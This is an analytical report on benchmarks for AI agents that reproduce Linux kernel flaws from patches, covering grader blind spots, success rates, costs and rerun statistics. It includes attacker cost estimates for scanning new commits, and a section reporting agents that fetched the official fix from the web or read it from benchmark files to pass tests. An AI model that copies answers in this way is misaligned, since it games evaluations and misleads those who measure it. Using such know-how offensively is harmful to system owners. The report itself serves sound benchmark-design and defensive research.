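Crash-based graders also miss flaws that do damage without an invalid memory access. A recent example is Copy Fail, which Techzine describes as a logic flaw in the kernel's cryptographic code, meaning that the code runs as written but allows something it shouldn't. The security firm xint.io disclosed the flaw on 29 April 2026 (VulnCheck, 2026), and the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* lists it as actively exploited.

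KASAN tracks which memory the kernel may currently use, but not who should be allowed to change the contents. The kernel keeps copies of recently used files in the page cache. If a logic flaw lets an ordinary user change the cached copy of a protected file, the kernel writes to memory that is allocated and in bounds. KASAN should report nothing, and the machine keeps running. The attacker may still be able to gain root if other programs trust that file.

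An agent could reproduce a flaw that doesn't crash the kernel and still fail K-Repro's grader, which checks for a crash. The two-build test would also fail it, because neither build would crash. Capturing a flag would work only if the agent also built the full exploit. To grade the trigger alone, researchers would need a check specific to the flaw, such as placing a protected file on the test machine and seeing whether its contents appear to have changed.

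Human reviewers have a similar difficulty. InfoQ (2026) points out that standard code review isn't designed to check where a piece of memory came from and whether the kernel should be writing to it.

The blind spot hardly affects K-Repro's own score, because 98 of the 100 flaws are use-after-free, double-free or out-of-bounds errors, which KASAN is designed to catch. It matters more for what the score can predict. A month after Copy Fail, VulnCheck counted at least five recent Linux root flaws with similar themes and exploit paths. The security company Sysdig, quoted by InfoQ, calls flaws that write to the page cache a recurring class, with Dirty Frag the latest example. SiCk built an exploit for Dirty Frag from a public commit within two days. A crash-based benchmark would probably have recorded this as a failure, at least if SiCk had stopped after triggering the flaw.

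### Crashes that no attacker can use

A crash can also be real and come from the assigned flaw, yet be useless to an attacker. For example, the kernel might mishandle an unusual option on its boot command line, the list of settings it reads at startup, but anyone who can edit that list normally controls the machine already. Or a calculation might go wrong only when the system clock is set close to 1970, the year from which Linux counts time. An ordinary user can't change the clock, and few real machines have clocks that far off.

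Both bugs deserve a fix, and an agent that triggers them has shown that it understands the code. The two-build test doesn't screen them out, because the patch does stop the crash. To exclude them, a benchmark has to specify what the attacker may do and enforce those limits, for example by starting the machine with normal settings and running the program from an ordinary account.

This concern applies more to K-Repro's second set of cases than to its first. An unprivileged user can reach every kernelCTF flaw by at least one route, but that is not guaranteed for the 85 syzbot cases. Pu and colleagues note that syzbot tests the whole kernel, including interfaces closed to unprivileged users. A crash in that set shows that the agent can reproduce a bug, but the bug may not be a security problem in practice.

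### Answers left within reach

Even a careful grader can give a misleading result if the agent found the answer instead of working it out. Le and colleagues at Northwestern University studied this problem in vulnerability-patching benchmarks, where the agent writes the fix. They assembled 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects and examined individual runs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.5.

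In one run, on a bug in a Go compression package, the default settings let the agent use the web. Its first four actions after reading the bug description were web requests, and the fourth retrieved the official fix. The agent then submitted a patch based on that fix, cited the URL it had copied from, and passed the tests.

For another bug, Le and colleagues deliberately left the project's full git history in the agent's workspace. The bug description mentioned an earlier, related issue. The agent looked up that issue in the history, found a commit with the same change as the official fix, and followed it almost line by line. Le and colleagues don't consider this malicious, since a human developer would have done the same.

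An agent can also find the answer in the benchmark's own files. An early version of the Northwestern setup ran the agent as root and let it read a folder of information about the test. When Le and colleagues recreated this setup, the agent opened a configuration file that contained the location of the official fix, and its code changes were identical to that fix.

The researchers set up two of these three situations on purpose, so the runs are better evidence of what agents do when an answer is available than of how often one is available. But the conditions are common: Le and colleagues surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets used for patching research, and none blocked internet access at the network level. SEC-bench, for example, kept the full project history and allowed outgoing connections.

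These results don't carry over directly to kernel reproduction. K-Repro's agent already has the fix, so finding it again would not help. The benchmark instead needs to keep the agent from finding a program that triggers the flaw. A leak is more serious here because the published kernelCTF exploits include readable source code. When Le and colleagues showed agents a readable Go program that triggered the bug, the share of patches that stopped the crash rose from 69% to 95%. For C and C++ bugs, where the trigger was mostly an opaque data file, the share stayed at 92%.

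Turning off an agent's web search tool doesn't keep these exploits out of reach, because an agent with a command line can download pages in other ways. K-Repro's agent has a command line outside the virtual machine, and Pu and colleagues don't describe how they control internet access. ExploitGym sends all traffic through a gateway that permits only package downloads and the tools for building Google's V8 browser engine. This leaves a small gap, because ExploitGym withholds the fix by default, but Ubuntu's package archive includes kernel source code with recent fixes. Xiao and colleagues gave their agents no internet access.

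A project's history can also reveal a trigger, because developers sometimes add a test for the bug with the fix or shortly afterwards. Xiao and colleagues removed such tests from the Firefox patches they gave the agent. K-Repro's agent may have been able to read the kernel's history, since Pu and colleagues told it not to use git to look up commit messages in an experiment that withheld them. They checked the records and found that it had followed the instruction. Deleting the history is safer than relying on the agent to follow instructions, and in their standard setup Le and colleagues replace it with a new one containing only the buggy version.

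Benchmarks that run several attempts at the same flaw also need to hide the program from the previous attempt. If a working program is still in the workspace, the next agent can submit it again, and even a grader that reruns everything on a fresh machine would pass it.

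## What one attempt per flaw showed

K-Repro's agent attempted each of the 100 kernelCTF flaws once per model setting. It got an accepted crash in 56 cases at XHigh and in 47 at Medium.

If the 100 cases were a random sample of similar flaws, the true success rate could be from about 46% to 65% for XHigh and from 38% to 57% for Medium (95% confidence intervals, calculated from the counts). These ranges overlap, so XHigh's nine-case lead could be due to chance. When Pu and colleagues ran XHigh again, it solved only 52 cases. The intervals don't apply to other kinds of flaw, because the 100 cases are not a random sample of kernel bugs.

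### Time and cost

| | XHigh | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, all runs | 19 minutes | 34 minutes |
| Average time, successful runs | 12 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Average time, failed runs | 29 minutes | 47 minutes |
| Average cost, all runs | $4.02 | $4.66 |
| Average cost, successful runs | $2.49 | $2.57 |
| Average cost, failed runs | $5.96 | $6.52 |
| Total cost divided by successes (arithmetic) | about $7.20 | about $9.90 |

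The last row is the most useful for estimating the cost of a working trigger, since nobody knows beforehand which runs will fail. Failed runs accounted for about two-thirds of the money spent at XHigh. XHigh, the stronger setting, also cost less than Medium, probably because it needed fewer steps, averaging 130 tool calls per case compared with 165 for Medium.

Successful runs finished early. The slowest XHigh success took 34 minutes, and only two Medium successes took more than an hour. The longest failed XHigh run ended after 71 minutes, with almost nine hours of its time budget left, even though the agent had been told to keep going. Some of the failed runs might have succeeded if the agent had been forced to continue, but the early successes suggest that extra time alone would not have helped much.

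These times are much shorter than the patch gap, which often lasts weeks. The costs are low enough that an attacker would not need to choose commits very carefully. At $4 to $6 per run, trying all of the roughly 200 commits that enter the mainline each day would cost about $800 to $1,200. Most of those runs would produce nothing, because most commits don't fix a vulnerability.

### Which flaws were harder

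Race conditions were much harder for the agent than other flaws. XHigh solved 29% of them and 64% of the rest. If races were no harder, a gap this wide would occur by chance less than 1% of the time (arithmetic). One likely reason is that even a correct program can fail to trigger the race on most tries.

| Type of flaw | XHigh | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Race conditions | 7 of 24 (29%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
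| All other flaws | 49 of 76 (64%) | 42 of 76 (55%) |
| Out-of-bounds, no race | 13 of 15 (87%) | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Use-after-free or double-free, no race | 36 of 60 (60%) | 29 of 60 (48%) |

The headline rate therefore depends on how many races a benchmark contains. Without them, XHigh's score would have been 64% instead of 56%.

Use-after-free and double-free flaws were also harder than out-of-bounds errors. Races were much rarer among the out-of-bounds cases (one of 16), which could have explained the difference, so Pu and colleagues compared the flaw types separately among races and non-races, then combined the results. At XHigh, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) for use-after-free and double-free flaws were about a fifth of those for out-of-bounds errors (p = 0.023), and at Medium about an eighth (p = 0.002).

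A plausible reason is that an out-of-bounds error often results from a number that is too large, and the patch usually shows the missing check. For a use-after-free, the agent has to work out when the kernel frees an object and which other kernel code still holds its address, and the two pieces of code may be in different files. The estimate is based on only 16 out-of-bounds cases, two of which failed, so the size of the difference is quite uncertain.

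Pu and colleagues found no clear difference between kernel subsystems. XHigh solved 28 of 50 flaws in general networking code, 18 of 34 in netfilter, 4 of 7 in BPF and 6 of 9 elsewhere. But with groups this small, a large difference could go undetected. For example, the BPF result is consistent with a true rate from about 25% to 84% (calculated from the counts above).

Results were more uneven on the 85 syzbot flaws. Adding up the published groups gives 18 of 21 flaws reproduced in networking, netfilter and wireless, and 12 of 21 in file systems, assuming that no flaw appears in two groups. The difference could be chance, particularly since nobody planned this comparison in advance. Even so, a success rate measured mostly on networking flaws may not hold for file systems.

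Commit messages that disclosed more about a flaw went with higher success, while the date of the fix made no statistically clear difference.

### Why runs failed

Pu and colleagues conclude that getting the kernel to run the relevant code is rarely the main obstacle. The agent set breakpoints in 29 of the 44 failed XHigh runs, and in all 29 the kernel stopped at one or more of them. This evidence is somewhat indirect, since the agent chose where to put the breakpoints and may have chosen the wrong place.

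The review of 13 cases that no setting solved found that the agent's diagnosis of the flaw was wrong or incomplete in eight. In two others, the agent failed to hit a short race window, and in the remaining three the test environment was at fault.

In one of the eight, the patch blocked one way of deactivating a netfilter object, and the commit message mentioned the same kind of object. The agent concluded that the kernel was freeing this object while a background clean-up task still held its address. It spent the run trying to cause that error and never corrupted any memory. In the human exploit, the damage happens to a different, related object, which appears in neither the code change nor the message. The agent's theory was reasonable given the patch, but the agent did not drop it when the expected corruption never appeared.

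Another flaw shows that success can depend on which files the agent reads. The flaw can trigger only when the kernel selects a particular implementation of a cryptographic function. Most agents read the interface definitions and never learned that the choice mattered. One agent, in one of the study's experimental settings, searched the code behind the interface, found the condition and reproduced the flaw. Agents failed in all the other settings.

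Most of the failures in the review were the agent's own, but the three environment faults mean the headline rate slightly understates what the agent can do. Removing those three cases raises it from 56% to 58%. If the environment caused the same share of all 44 failures, about ten cases would have been impossible, and removing them would raise the rate to 62%. That estimate is probably too high, because some of the 44 succeeded in later runs, and cases with a write-up may differ from those without one.

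### Giving the search to a fuzzer

Wrong diagnoses and missed race windows need different remedies. Pu and colleagues suggested combining language models with fuzzing to deal with races, and several of them later built such a system, described in *SyzHarness* (Li, Pu and colleagues, 2026). The language model writes a program that sets up the conditions for the flaw but leaves uncertain values, such as sizes and flags, open. Syzkaller, the fuzzer behind syzbot, then tries thousands of values. If nothing crashes, the model receives feedback on whether the program reached the patched file, function and lines, and it revises the program. This repeats for up to five rounds within about 24 hours.

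One flaw in the code for storage devices shows why pairing a language model with a fuzzer helps. The patch showed which field mattered and which range of values the kernel should have rejected. A language model working alone picked a value in that range, but the kernel returned an ordinary error. Only a different value in the range caused a crash, and the fuzzer found it.

SyzHarness reproduced 78 of 100 kernelCTF flaws. Its set is probably almost the same as K-Repro's, since both contain 24 races and 76 other flaws and the same team selected them by nearly the same rules. Much of the gain seems to come from the method:

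- With GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the model behind K-Repro's XHigh setting, SyzHarness reproduced 70%, compared with K-Repro's 56%.
- Moving to the newer GPT-5.2 Codex raised this to 78%.
- On a mixed set of 60 flaws, GPT-5.2 Codex solved 65% when it had to write the complete program itself, and 78% with the fuzzer.

The difference on the mixed set is only eight cases, so it could be partly due to chance. SyzHarness also had more time per flaw than K-Repro and a server running 32 fuzzing threads. Its successes took an average of 2.9 hours, while K-Repro's took 12 minutes. The language model cost only about $2 per case because fuzzing adds no model charges.

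The largest change was in races. K-Repro's XHigh had reproduced seven, while SyzHarness reproduced 19 of 24 (79%), about the same as its rate for other flaws (78%). A fuzzer runs the same set-up repeatedly with slightly different values and timing, so it gets many chances to hit a window that one careful attempt would miss. K-Repro's poor results on races therefore seem to reflect how its agent worked more than any general limit of language models. SyzHarness also reproduced use-after-free flaws almost as often as out-of-bounds errors (79% and 82%), though the use-after-free flaws took longer.

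Misunderstanding the flaw remained the main cause of failure. Of the 20 cases in which SyzHarness found no crash to check, 14 had the wrong set-up, such as a missing operation or an incompatible combination of objects. Another four missed a race window, and two had small errors in the order of steps or in a value. A fuzzer can't make up for a wrong theory of the flaw, because it only searches the values the model left open.

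SyzHarness also used a stricter grader than K-Repro. The grader ran each candidate repeatedly on two builds and required the crash to match the flaw. This check rejected two of 80 candidate successes. At that rate, about one of K-Repro's 47 Medium successes would be false. The true number could be higher, because K-Repro's agent can run any command and so has more ways to crash the kernel by accident, while SyzHarness restricts the fuzzer to one purpose-built program.

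If the two case sets are the same, SyzHarness reproduced at least 22 of the 44 flaws that XHigh missed in its first run. It used the same type of kernel configuration, so the environment probably explains at most half of those failures.

None of this is an independent replication. Five of the seven SyzHarness researchers also worked on K-Repro.

### How large the lead over SyzDirect is

Pu and colleagues also compared K-Repro with the directed fuzzer SyzDirect. XHigh solved 57 of the 85 syzbot flaws (67%) with one run per flaw. SyzDirect's developers had reported success on 42 of the original 100 flaws. They ran the fuzzer ten times per flaw, for up to 24 hours each time, and counted a flaw as a success if at least one run succeeded.

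The two percentages have different denominators because the K-Repro test leaves out 15 of the original 100 flaws. SyzDirect solved 42 of the 100, and up to 15 of those could be among the missing flaws, so it solved between 27 and 42 of the shared 85, or 32% to 49%. K-Repro's rate on the same 85 is 18 to 35 percentage points higher. Even if K-Repro had failed on all 15 missing flaws, it would have solved 57 of 100, compared with SyzDirect's 42.

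Counting the best of ten runs overstates SyzDirect's performance. At least ten of its 42 successes came in only one or two of the ten runs, so a single run would often have missed them. Li, Pu and colleagues later reran SyzDirect once per flaw, and it reproduced 25 of 100.

| System | Flaws | Runs per flaw | How researchers confirmed success | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-Repro, XHigh | 85 | 1 | any kernel crash | 57 (67%) |
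| SyzDirect, original test | 100 | 10 | manual check of each crash | 42 (42%) |
| SyzDirect, rerun | 100 | 1 | comparison with the patched kernel | 25 (25%) |
| SyzHarness | 100 | 1 | comparison with the patched kernel | 73 (73%) |

Li, Pu and colleagues explain the drop from 42 to 25 by the number of runs. That is probably the main reason, but they also used a different check and different hardware. By the same reasoning about the 15 missing flaws, SyzDirect's single-run rate on the shared 85 would work out to between 12% and 29%. K-Repro's lead per attempt is then at least 37 percentage points, before subtracting any of its crashes that would have failed the stricter check.

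The systems also started from different information. SyzDirect's developers chose a target line for each flaw by hand, using its crash report. K-Repro's agent had to work out the target from the patch, but it could read the commit message, which a fuzzer cannot use. It is unclear which system had the easier start.

The speed comparison favors K-Repro because it treats failed runs differently for the two systems. Pu and colleagues give an average of 17 minutes for K-Repro's successes and 11.7 hours for SyzDirect's, a factor of about 41. The SyzDirect figure averages all ten runs for each flaw it solved and counts every failed run as 24 hours, so a flaw that it triggered only once, after 12 hours, would enter the average at almost 23 hours. K-Repro's figure leaves out failed runs. Including them raises its average to 22 minutes, so K-Repro is almost certainly much faster, though the factor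 of 41 is too high.

K-Repro's agent scored higher on the syzbot flaws than on the kernelCTF flaws. However, SyzDirect's developers had excluded syzbot flaws that a known program could not trigger reliably, which removes many difficult races. XHigh scored 67% on the syzbot flaws, close to its 64% on the kernelCTF flaws that are not races, so the higher score does not mean that the agent is better at unfamiliar parts of the kernel.

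### Patches that nobody had reproduced

These rates are all for flaws that somebody had already triggered. Li, Pu and colleagues also collected 64 patches from 2026 that had no public PoC and no entry in the public vulnerability catalogue at the time. They used a language model to pick fixes for use-after-free and out-of-bounds errors that an ordinary user could probably reach. SyzHarness reproduced 29 of the 64 (45%), compared with 78% on kernelCTF.

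Much of the difference may come from patches whose flaws no system could have reproduced on the test kernel. The researchers examined ten of the 35 failures and found that eight needed kernel features missing from the configuration, such as drivers for particular Wi-Fi or graphics chips. If the same share of all the failures had this cause, about 36 of the patches could have been reproduced, and SyzHarness would have solved 81% of them (this report's calculation). A sample of ten is too small to rely on, but it suggests that SyzHarness was not much worse at fresh patches when the test kernel could reproduce the flaw.

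The 45% figure is more realistic for an attacker choosing among new commits. It still depends on the language model choosing promising patches, and a less selective approach would succeed less often.

Li, Pu and colleagues also assessed how serious ten of these bugs were. For three, the first error KASAN reported was a write to invalid memory, which is generally more useful to an attacker than a read. Four others began with an invalid read but later led to an invalid write. The researchers relied on crash reports and source code and didn't build exploits, so their analysis shows that the bugs might be exploitable but not that the system could turn them into attacks.

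### A claim of 95%

The team behind VEGA, an AI tool meant mainly to find new kernel bugs, claims a 95% success rate on kernelCTF cases, the highest figure for these flaws. The claim appears on a slide for Netdev 0x1A, a 2026 Linux networking conference. The team belongs to the company Nebula Security and includes some of K-Repro's authors. Tan (2026), in *[RFC] VEGA*, told kernel developers in July that VEGA had begun in February as a side project and had since found hundreds of valid bugs. netdevconf lists a talk by Tan on VEGA at the conference.

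The 56% and 95% results come from different tests and are not directly comparable. VEGA's usual input contains more information than a patch, so its agent may have started with part of the diagnosis that K-Repro's agent often got wrong. The slide also does not give the number of attempts, and a flaw solved once in many tries would not count as a success in a single-run test. The team does not appear to have published a paper on the result, and no independent group appears to have replicated it.

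The claim still plausibly shows the direction of progress, since SyzHarness reached 78% from the patch alone with a documented method. Success on kernelCTF flaws is also different from success on bugs that such tools find themselves. In *From Findings to Fixes* (2026), a talk based on sorting through more than 1,000 kernel bugs, Tan warns that AI-generated reports may lack a working reproducer or describe conditions that don't trigger the bug.

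## How to read repeated attempts at the same flaws

XHigh solved 56 of the 100 kernelCTF cases with one attempt at each. Because a second attempt might have gone differently, Pu and colleagues ran it again on all 100 under identical settings, and it solved 52. The average cost changed by less than 5%, and the average run time rose from 19 to 23 minutes.

The two totals are close, but the agent did not solve the same cases each time:

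| Result of the two runs | Cases |
|---|---|
| Solved both times | 45 |
| Solved only the first time | 11 |
| Solved only the second time | 7 |
| Solved neither time | 37 |

The drop from 56 to 52 could easily be chance. The 18 cases with mixed results split 11 to 7, and 18 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about half the time (p = 0.48, calculated here). This is a McNemar test, which *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses to compare an agent's results on the same tasks under different settings.

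Pu and colleagues then retried the 37 cases that had failed twice. The third run solved one of them, and further rounds solved none. This brought the number of cases solved at least once to 64, which the paper reports as a 64% success rate for repeated runs.

### Why identical runs differ

A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually picking it at random from the likely candidates. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a small difference near the start can make two runs diverge.

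In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues for an agent to fix. They ran each of twelve combinations of model, agent program and randomness setting ten times. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination.

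In one example, two runs began with the same 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code and fixed the issue. The model was set to pick the most likely token every time, which in theory removes the randomness, but tiny rounding differences in the computation were enough to make the runs diverge.

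K-Repro's virtual machine always starts from the same snapshot, so most of the variation in its results probably comes from the model, though race conditions also add some randomness.

### Three success rates

We can calculate three success rates from repeated runs. Suppose an agent tries a case n times and succeeds c times, and let C(a, b) be the number of ways to choose b items from a set of a items.

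- The single-run rate is c/n, averaged over the cases. It estimates the chance that one attempt succeeds.
- The best-of-k rate, or pass@k, is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), averaged over the cases. It estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.
- The all-of-k rate, or pass^k, is C(c, k)/C(n, k), averaged over the cases. It estimates the chance that all k attempts succeed.

The formulas count combinations of runs. If an agent solved a case in three of ten runs, the ten runs form 45 possible pairs. Both runs failed in 21 of those pairs, and both succeeded in three. The best-of-two rate for the case is therefore 1 − 21/45, or 53%, and the all-of-two rate is 3/45, or 7%.

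Calculating 1 − 0.7² from the observed 30% gives 51%, but this shortcut consistently underestimates the success rate, as Chen and colleagues showed in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the pass@k formula. An observed rate that is too low by chance lowers the result more than an equally large error upwards raises it. The counting formula avoids this bias but needs at least k runs per case, so three trials per case, the number in Anthropic's own tests, can't provide a best-of-ten rate.

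Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced the all-of-k rate in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. They argued that a business needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every time. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed about 61% of the retail tasks in a single run, but its all-of-eight rate was about 25%.

For K-Repro's two full runs, n is 2 and the formulas reduce to simple counts (arithmetic):

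| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single-run | (56 + 52) of 200 runs | 54% |
| Best-of-two | (45 + 11 + 7) of 100 cases | 63% |
| All-of-two | 45 of 100 cases | 45% |

The best-of-two and all-of-two rates can't be calculated from the 54% average alone. If every case had a 54% chance of success in each run, the best-of-two rate would be 79% (1 − 0.46²) and the all-of-two rate 29% (0.54²). The real rates are much closer together because the cases differ so much in difficulty. The agent solved 80% of the cases it had solved in the first run again in the second (45 of 56), but only 16% of those it had failed (7 of 44). A second attempt therefore adds much less than the 54% average suggests.

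### What the 64% measures

K-Repro's 64% is a best-of-k rate, with k at least four, so it counts every case the agent solved at least once. A solved case stayed in the total even if a later attempt failed, as happened in the second run with 11 of the 56 first-run successes, so more attempts could only raise the total. After the second run, the researchers retried only the failures, so the 64% isn't the chance that a single attempt succeeds. A system with a 5% chance of success on every attempt would also reach 64% after 20 rounds (1 − 0.95²⁰), although 95% of its attempts would fail.

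Pooling all the runs doesn't give a fair single-run rate either. If there was just one round after the third, the agent succeeded in 109 of 273 attempts, or 40%. This rate is too low because the extra attempts all went to the hardest cases. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes that the pass@k formula assumes independent attempts and a reasonably large n compared with k. When retries depend on earlier results, the number of successes no longer relates to the number of attempts as the formula assumes, so only the two full runs can be used to estimate the single-run rate.

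Selective retries are still useful in practice because they imitate someone who stops after getting a working program. The table shows the estimated cost of each round for such a person, calculated from the first run's average cost for successes and failures.

| Round | Cases tried | Newly solved | Cost per new success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 56 | $7 |
| Second | 44 | 7 | $34 |
| Third | 37 | 1 | $217 |
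| Fourth | 36 | 0 | none solved, about $215 spent |

By this estimate, the second round is still cheap but the third is not, at least for someone with no preference among the flaws. For someone who wants to reproduce one particular flaw, another attempt may still be worthwhile because it costs only about $6.

Retries also give a lenient grader more chances to be wrong. Pu and colleagues describe a manual check only for the first run, and eight of the 64 cases came from later runs. Suppose a failed case had a 2% chance per run of crashing the kernel through some other bug. The 117 retries in the table would then produce about two false successes, a quarter of the eight. There is no evidence that this happened, but a best-of-k rate needs a stricter check than a single-run rate because an accidental crash in any run counts as a success.

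### How precise the single-run rate is

K-Repro's 54% could estimate either the agent's average success over endless reruns on these 100 flaws or its success on similar flaws that nobody has tested yet, and its likely error depends on which is meant. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, separates the two quantities. As the trade publication Executive Gov summarises the terms, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on a broader population of similar ones.

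The distinction matters because results vary for two reasons. Runs of the same case can end differently, and some cases are harder than others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that the two contributions add up:

total variance = variance between cases + average variance between runs of the same case

Variance measures spread, and for a result that is either success or failure it equals p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. With K-Repro's average success rate of 54%, the total variance is 0.54 × 0.46, or about 0.248.

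The two full runs give a rough estimate of how much of the variance in results comes from reruns. If a case has probability p of being solved in a run, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance between runs. K-Repro's runs disagreed on 18% of cases, so the average variance between runs is about 0.09. The remaining 0.158 is variance between cases. By this arithmetic, about 64% of the variance comes from differences between the flaws and 36% from differences between runs. The 64% is unrelated to the 64 solved cases. Because the estimate rests on only 18 disagreements, the share due to reruns could be anywhere from about a quarter to a little over half.

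The standard error is the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction. For the single-run rate, the standard errors in percentage points are (arithmetic):

| What the rate should describe | One run per case | Two runs | Endless runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 100 cases | 3.0 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Similar flaws | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |

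As an estimate for similar flaws, the 54% has a confidence interval of about 45% to 63%. Endless reruns would narrow it only slightly, because they provide no information about flaws outside the set. Adding 57 new cases, each tried once, would reduce the standard error as much as endlessly rerunning the original 100. If Pu and colleagues could have found 200 suitable cases, running each once would have given a standard error of 3.5 points, compared with 4.5 for running 100 cases twice each.

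Reruns help more on a benchmark where most cases are neither easy nor hopeless. In Miller's example, the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and reruns can remove up to two-thirds of the variance. K-Repro's flaws divide more sharply into ones the agent usually solves and ones it almost never solves, so reruns can remove only about a third. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes a study that used 52 identical runs of each pairing it tested, but all on a single task. This gives a detailed picture of run-to-run variation on that task but can't show how the result would change on another.

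Miller also warns against treating repeated answers to the same question as answers to different questions. Counting K-Repro's 200 runs as 200 separate cases would give a standard error of 3.5 points for similar flaws, but the correct figure is 4.5.

Even 4.5 may be too small. The formula assumes that the cases were drawn independently and at random from all similar flaws, but kernelCTF's cases were not, and many of them are in the same parts of the kernel. A system that gets one question right tends to get related questions right too, so each one adds less information. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error. The effect on K-Repro is probably much smaller, since Pu and colleagues found no clear difference between subsystems, but nobody has measured it.

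### Comparing two settings

Reruns are more useful for comparing two models or two versions of an agent on the same cases. If the same flaws are hard for both, that difficulty mostly cancels out of the difference between their scores. Sida Wang compared many pairs of language models this way in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) and found that variation between answers to the same question was typically the larger remaining source of error. Averaging over several runs reduces this error.

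XHigh solved an average of 54% of the cases over its two runs, seven points more than Medium solved in its one run. If Medium's results vary as much from run to run as XHigh's, the standard error of that lead on these 100 cases works out to 3.7 points. The lead is just under two standard errors, which is some, but not conclusive, evidence that XHigh is better on these flaws.

The same reasoning shows how many runs a comparison needs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated this for SWE-bench Verified, aiming for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. At the typical level of noise, detecting a two-point difference takes about nine runs of each agent, and a one-point difference about 36. K-Repro's benchmark has a fifth as many cases, so its scores are noisier. With a rerun standard error of 3 points, the same formula gives two runs of each setting to detect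 a ten-point difference, six for five points and 36 for two points. With only one run of each setting on the 100 cases, a gap of less than about eight points could well be noise.

The results of K-Repro's agent aren't unusually variable, though. A standard error of 3 points on 100 cases corresponds to about 1.3 on 500, close to Bjarnason and colleagues' median of 1.5.

### Whether the total has converged

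Pu and colleagues conclude that the set of solved cases converges after three runs. The evidence supports part of this claim, since later runs clearly solved far fewer new cases, and the counts fit a simple model in which 65 of the cases have an 83% chance of success on every run and the other 35 have no chance. If that model is right, then by arithmetic two runs should solve 45 cases twice and 18 once, leaving 37 unsolved, and a third run should solve one or two of those. The actual results match almost exactly.

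But a model that gives the hardest cases a small chance of being solved would fit nearly as well as one that gives them none. A few failures on any single case prove little. An agent with a 53% chance of solving the case on each run would still fail four times in a row about 5% of the time.

Pooling the 36 unsolved cases gives a tighter limit. If their average chance of success were 8% per run, a round would produce no successes about 5% of the time. One round without a success therefore limits the average to roughly 8%, and two would limit it to about 4%. Pu and colleagues don't state how many rounds they ran after the third.

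Small chances add up over many attempts. If all 36 cases had an 8% chance per run, ten more rounds would solve about 20 of them. At 4% per run, an attacker targeting one flaw could make 50 attempts for about $300 and have an 87% chance of at least one success. These figures are upper limits, not estimates, and the true chance may be zero for many of the 36. Still, one or two rounds without a new success are far too few to show that the total has stopped growing.

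A model that misinterprets a flaw is likely to repeat the mistake when run again with the same instructions, while a different system may avoid it. If SyzHarness used the same 100 cases, it solved at least 14 of these 36, since it failed on only 22 altogether. The limit of 64 applies to one model with one set of tools, not to automated systems in general.

### A flaw found 8 times in 100

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan (2025) ran OpenAI's o3 model 100 times on code containing a use-after-free that he had already found by hand in ksmbd, the kernel's file-sharing server. The model found the flaw in about 8% of runs. The task differed from K-Repro's because o3 had no patch and no tools. It read about 3,300 lines of code and reported any use-after-free it noticed, without having to trigger it.

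The model found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs. Heelan counts another 66 runs in which it reported no bug and 28 false alarms. These add up to 102, so at least one of the counts is slightly off or some runs were counted twice. Heelan doesn't explain the discrepancy.

At 8% per run, ten independent runs would find the flaw at least once about 57% of the time (1 − 0.92¹⁰). The pass@k formula gives 58%. But even 100 runs leave a low rate rather uncertain. The true chance per run could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%, so the chance of at least one success in ten runs works out to between 34% and 80%. K-Repro's hardest cases must have received at least four runs, and at 8% per run, four runs would all miss the flaw 72% of the time.

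Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and the older Sonnet 3.5 found it in none. Heelan describes o3 as two to three times better than Sonnet 3.7, but the difference between o3's 8 successes and Sonnet 3.7's 3 could be due to chance (p is about 0.2, calculated for this report). All three models are now well out of date.

The false alarms made the repeated runs less useful. Ten runs would produce 0.8 correct reports and 2.8 wrong ones on average, and somebody would have to tell them apart. When Heelan gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, it found the known flaw only once in 100 runs. Another report from those runs described a similar flaw that Heelan had not known about. He puts the ratio of useful to useless output in that test at about 1 to 50.

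Heelan argues in the comments that a high share of nonsense doesn't matter if the results can be verified, because a program can then filter it out. K-Repro has such a filter, which checks whether a proposed trigger crashes the kernel. A best-of-k rate is much more meaningful with this kind of check, because without one, more attempts also produce more false reports to examine.

### Which rate answers which question

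An attacker who can test in private needs only one success. Linux is free to download, so anyone who knows which kernel version a target runs can build a copy and let an agent try as many times as the budget allows. The relevant rate for this attacker is best-of-k, where k is that number of tries. Best-of-k is also the right rate for comparison with SyzDirect, whose 42 successes each needed only one working run out of ten. A fair comparison would give K-Repro ten runs as well, which nobody appears to have done on the syzbot flaws.

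A failed attempt to exploit a kernel flaw on the target itself can crash the machine, which may alert its owner and end the attack. The single-run success rate matters if the attacker gets only one try, and the all-of-k rate matters if every one of several tries has to work.

However, an attacker would usually run only the finished program on the target, without the agent that wrote it. K-Repro's rates measure how reliably the agent produces a program, not how reliably the program works. An agent might need five attempts to write a trigger that then works every time, or it might succeed at once with a program that wins a race only one time in ten. The median exploit in Shehada and Qian's Android study worked 90% of the time, and even at that rate the chance of five successes in a row is only 59%.

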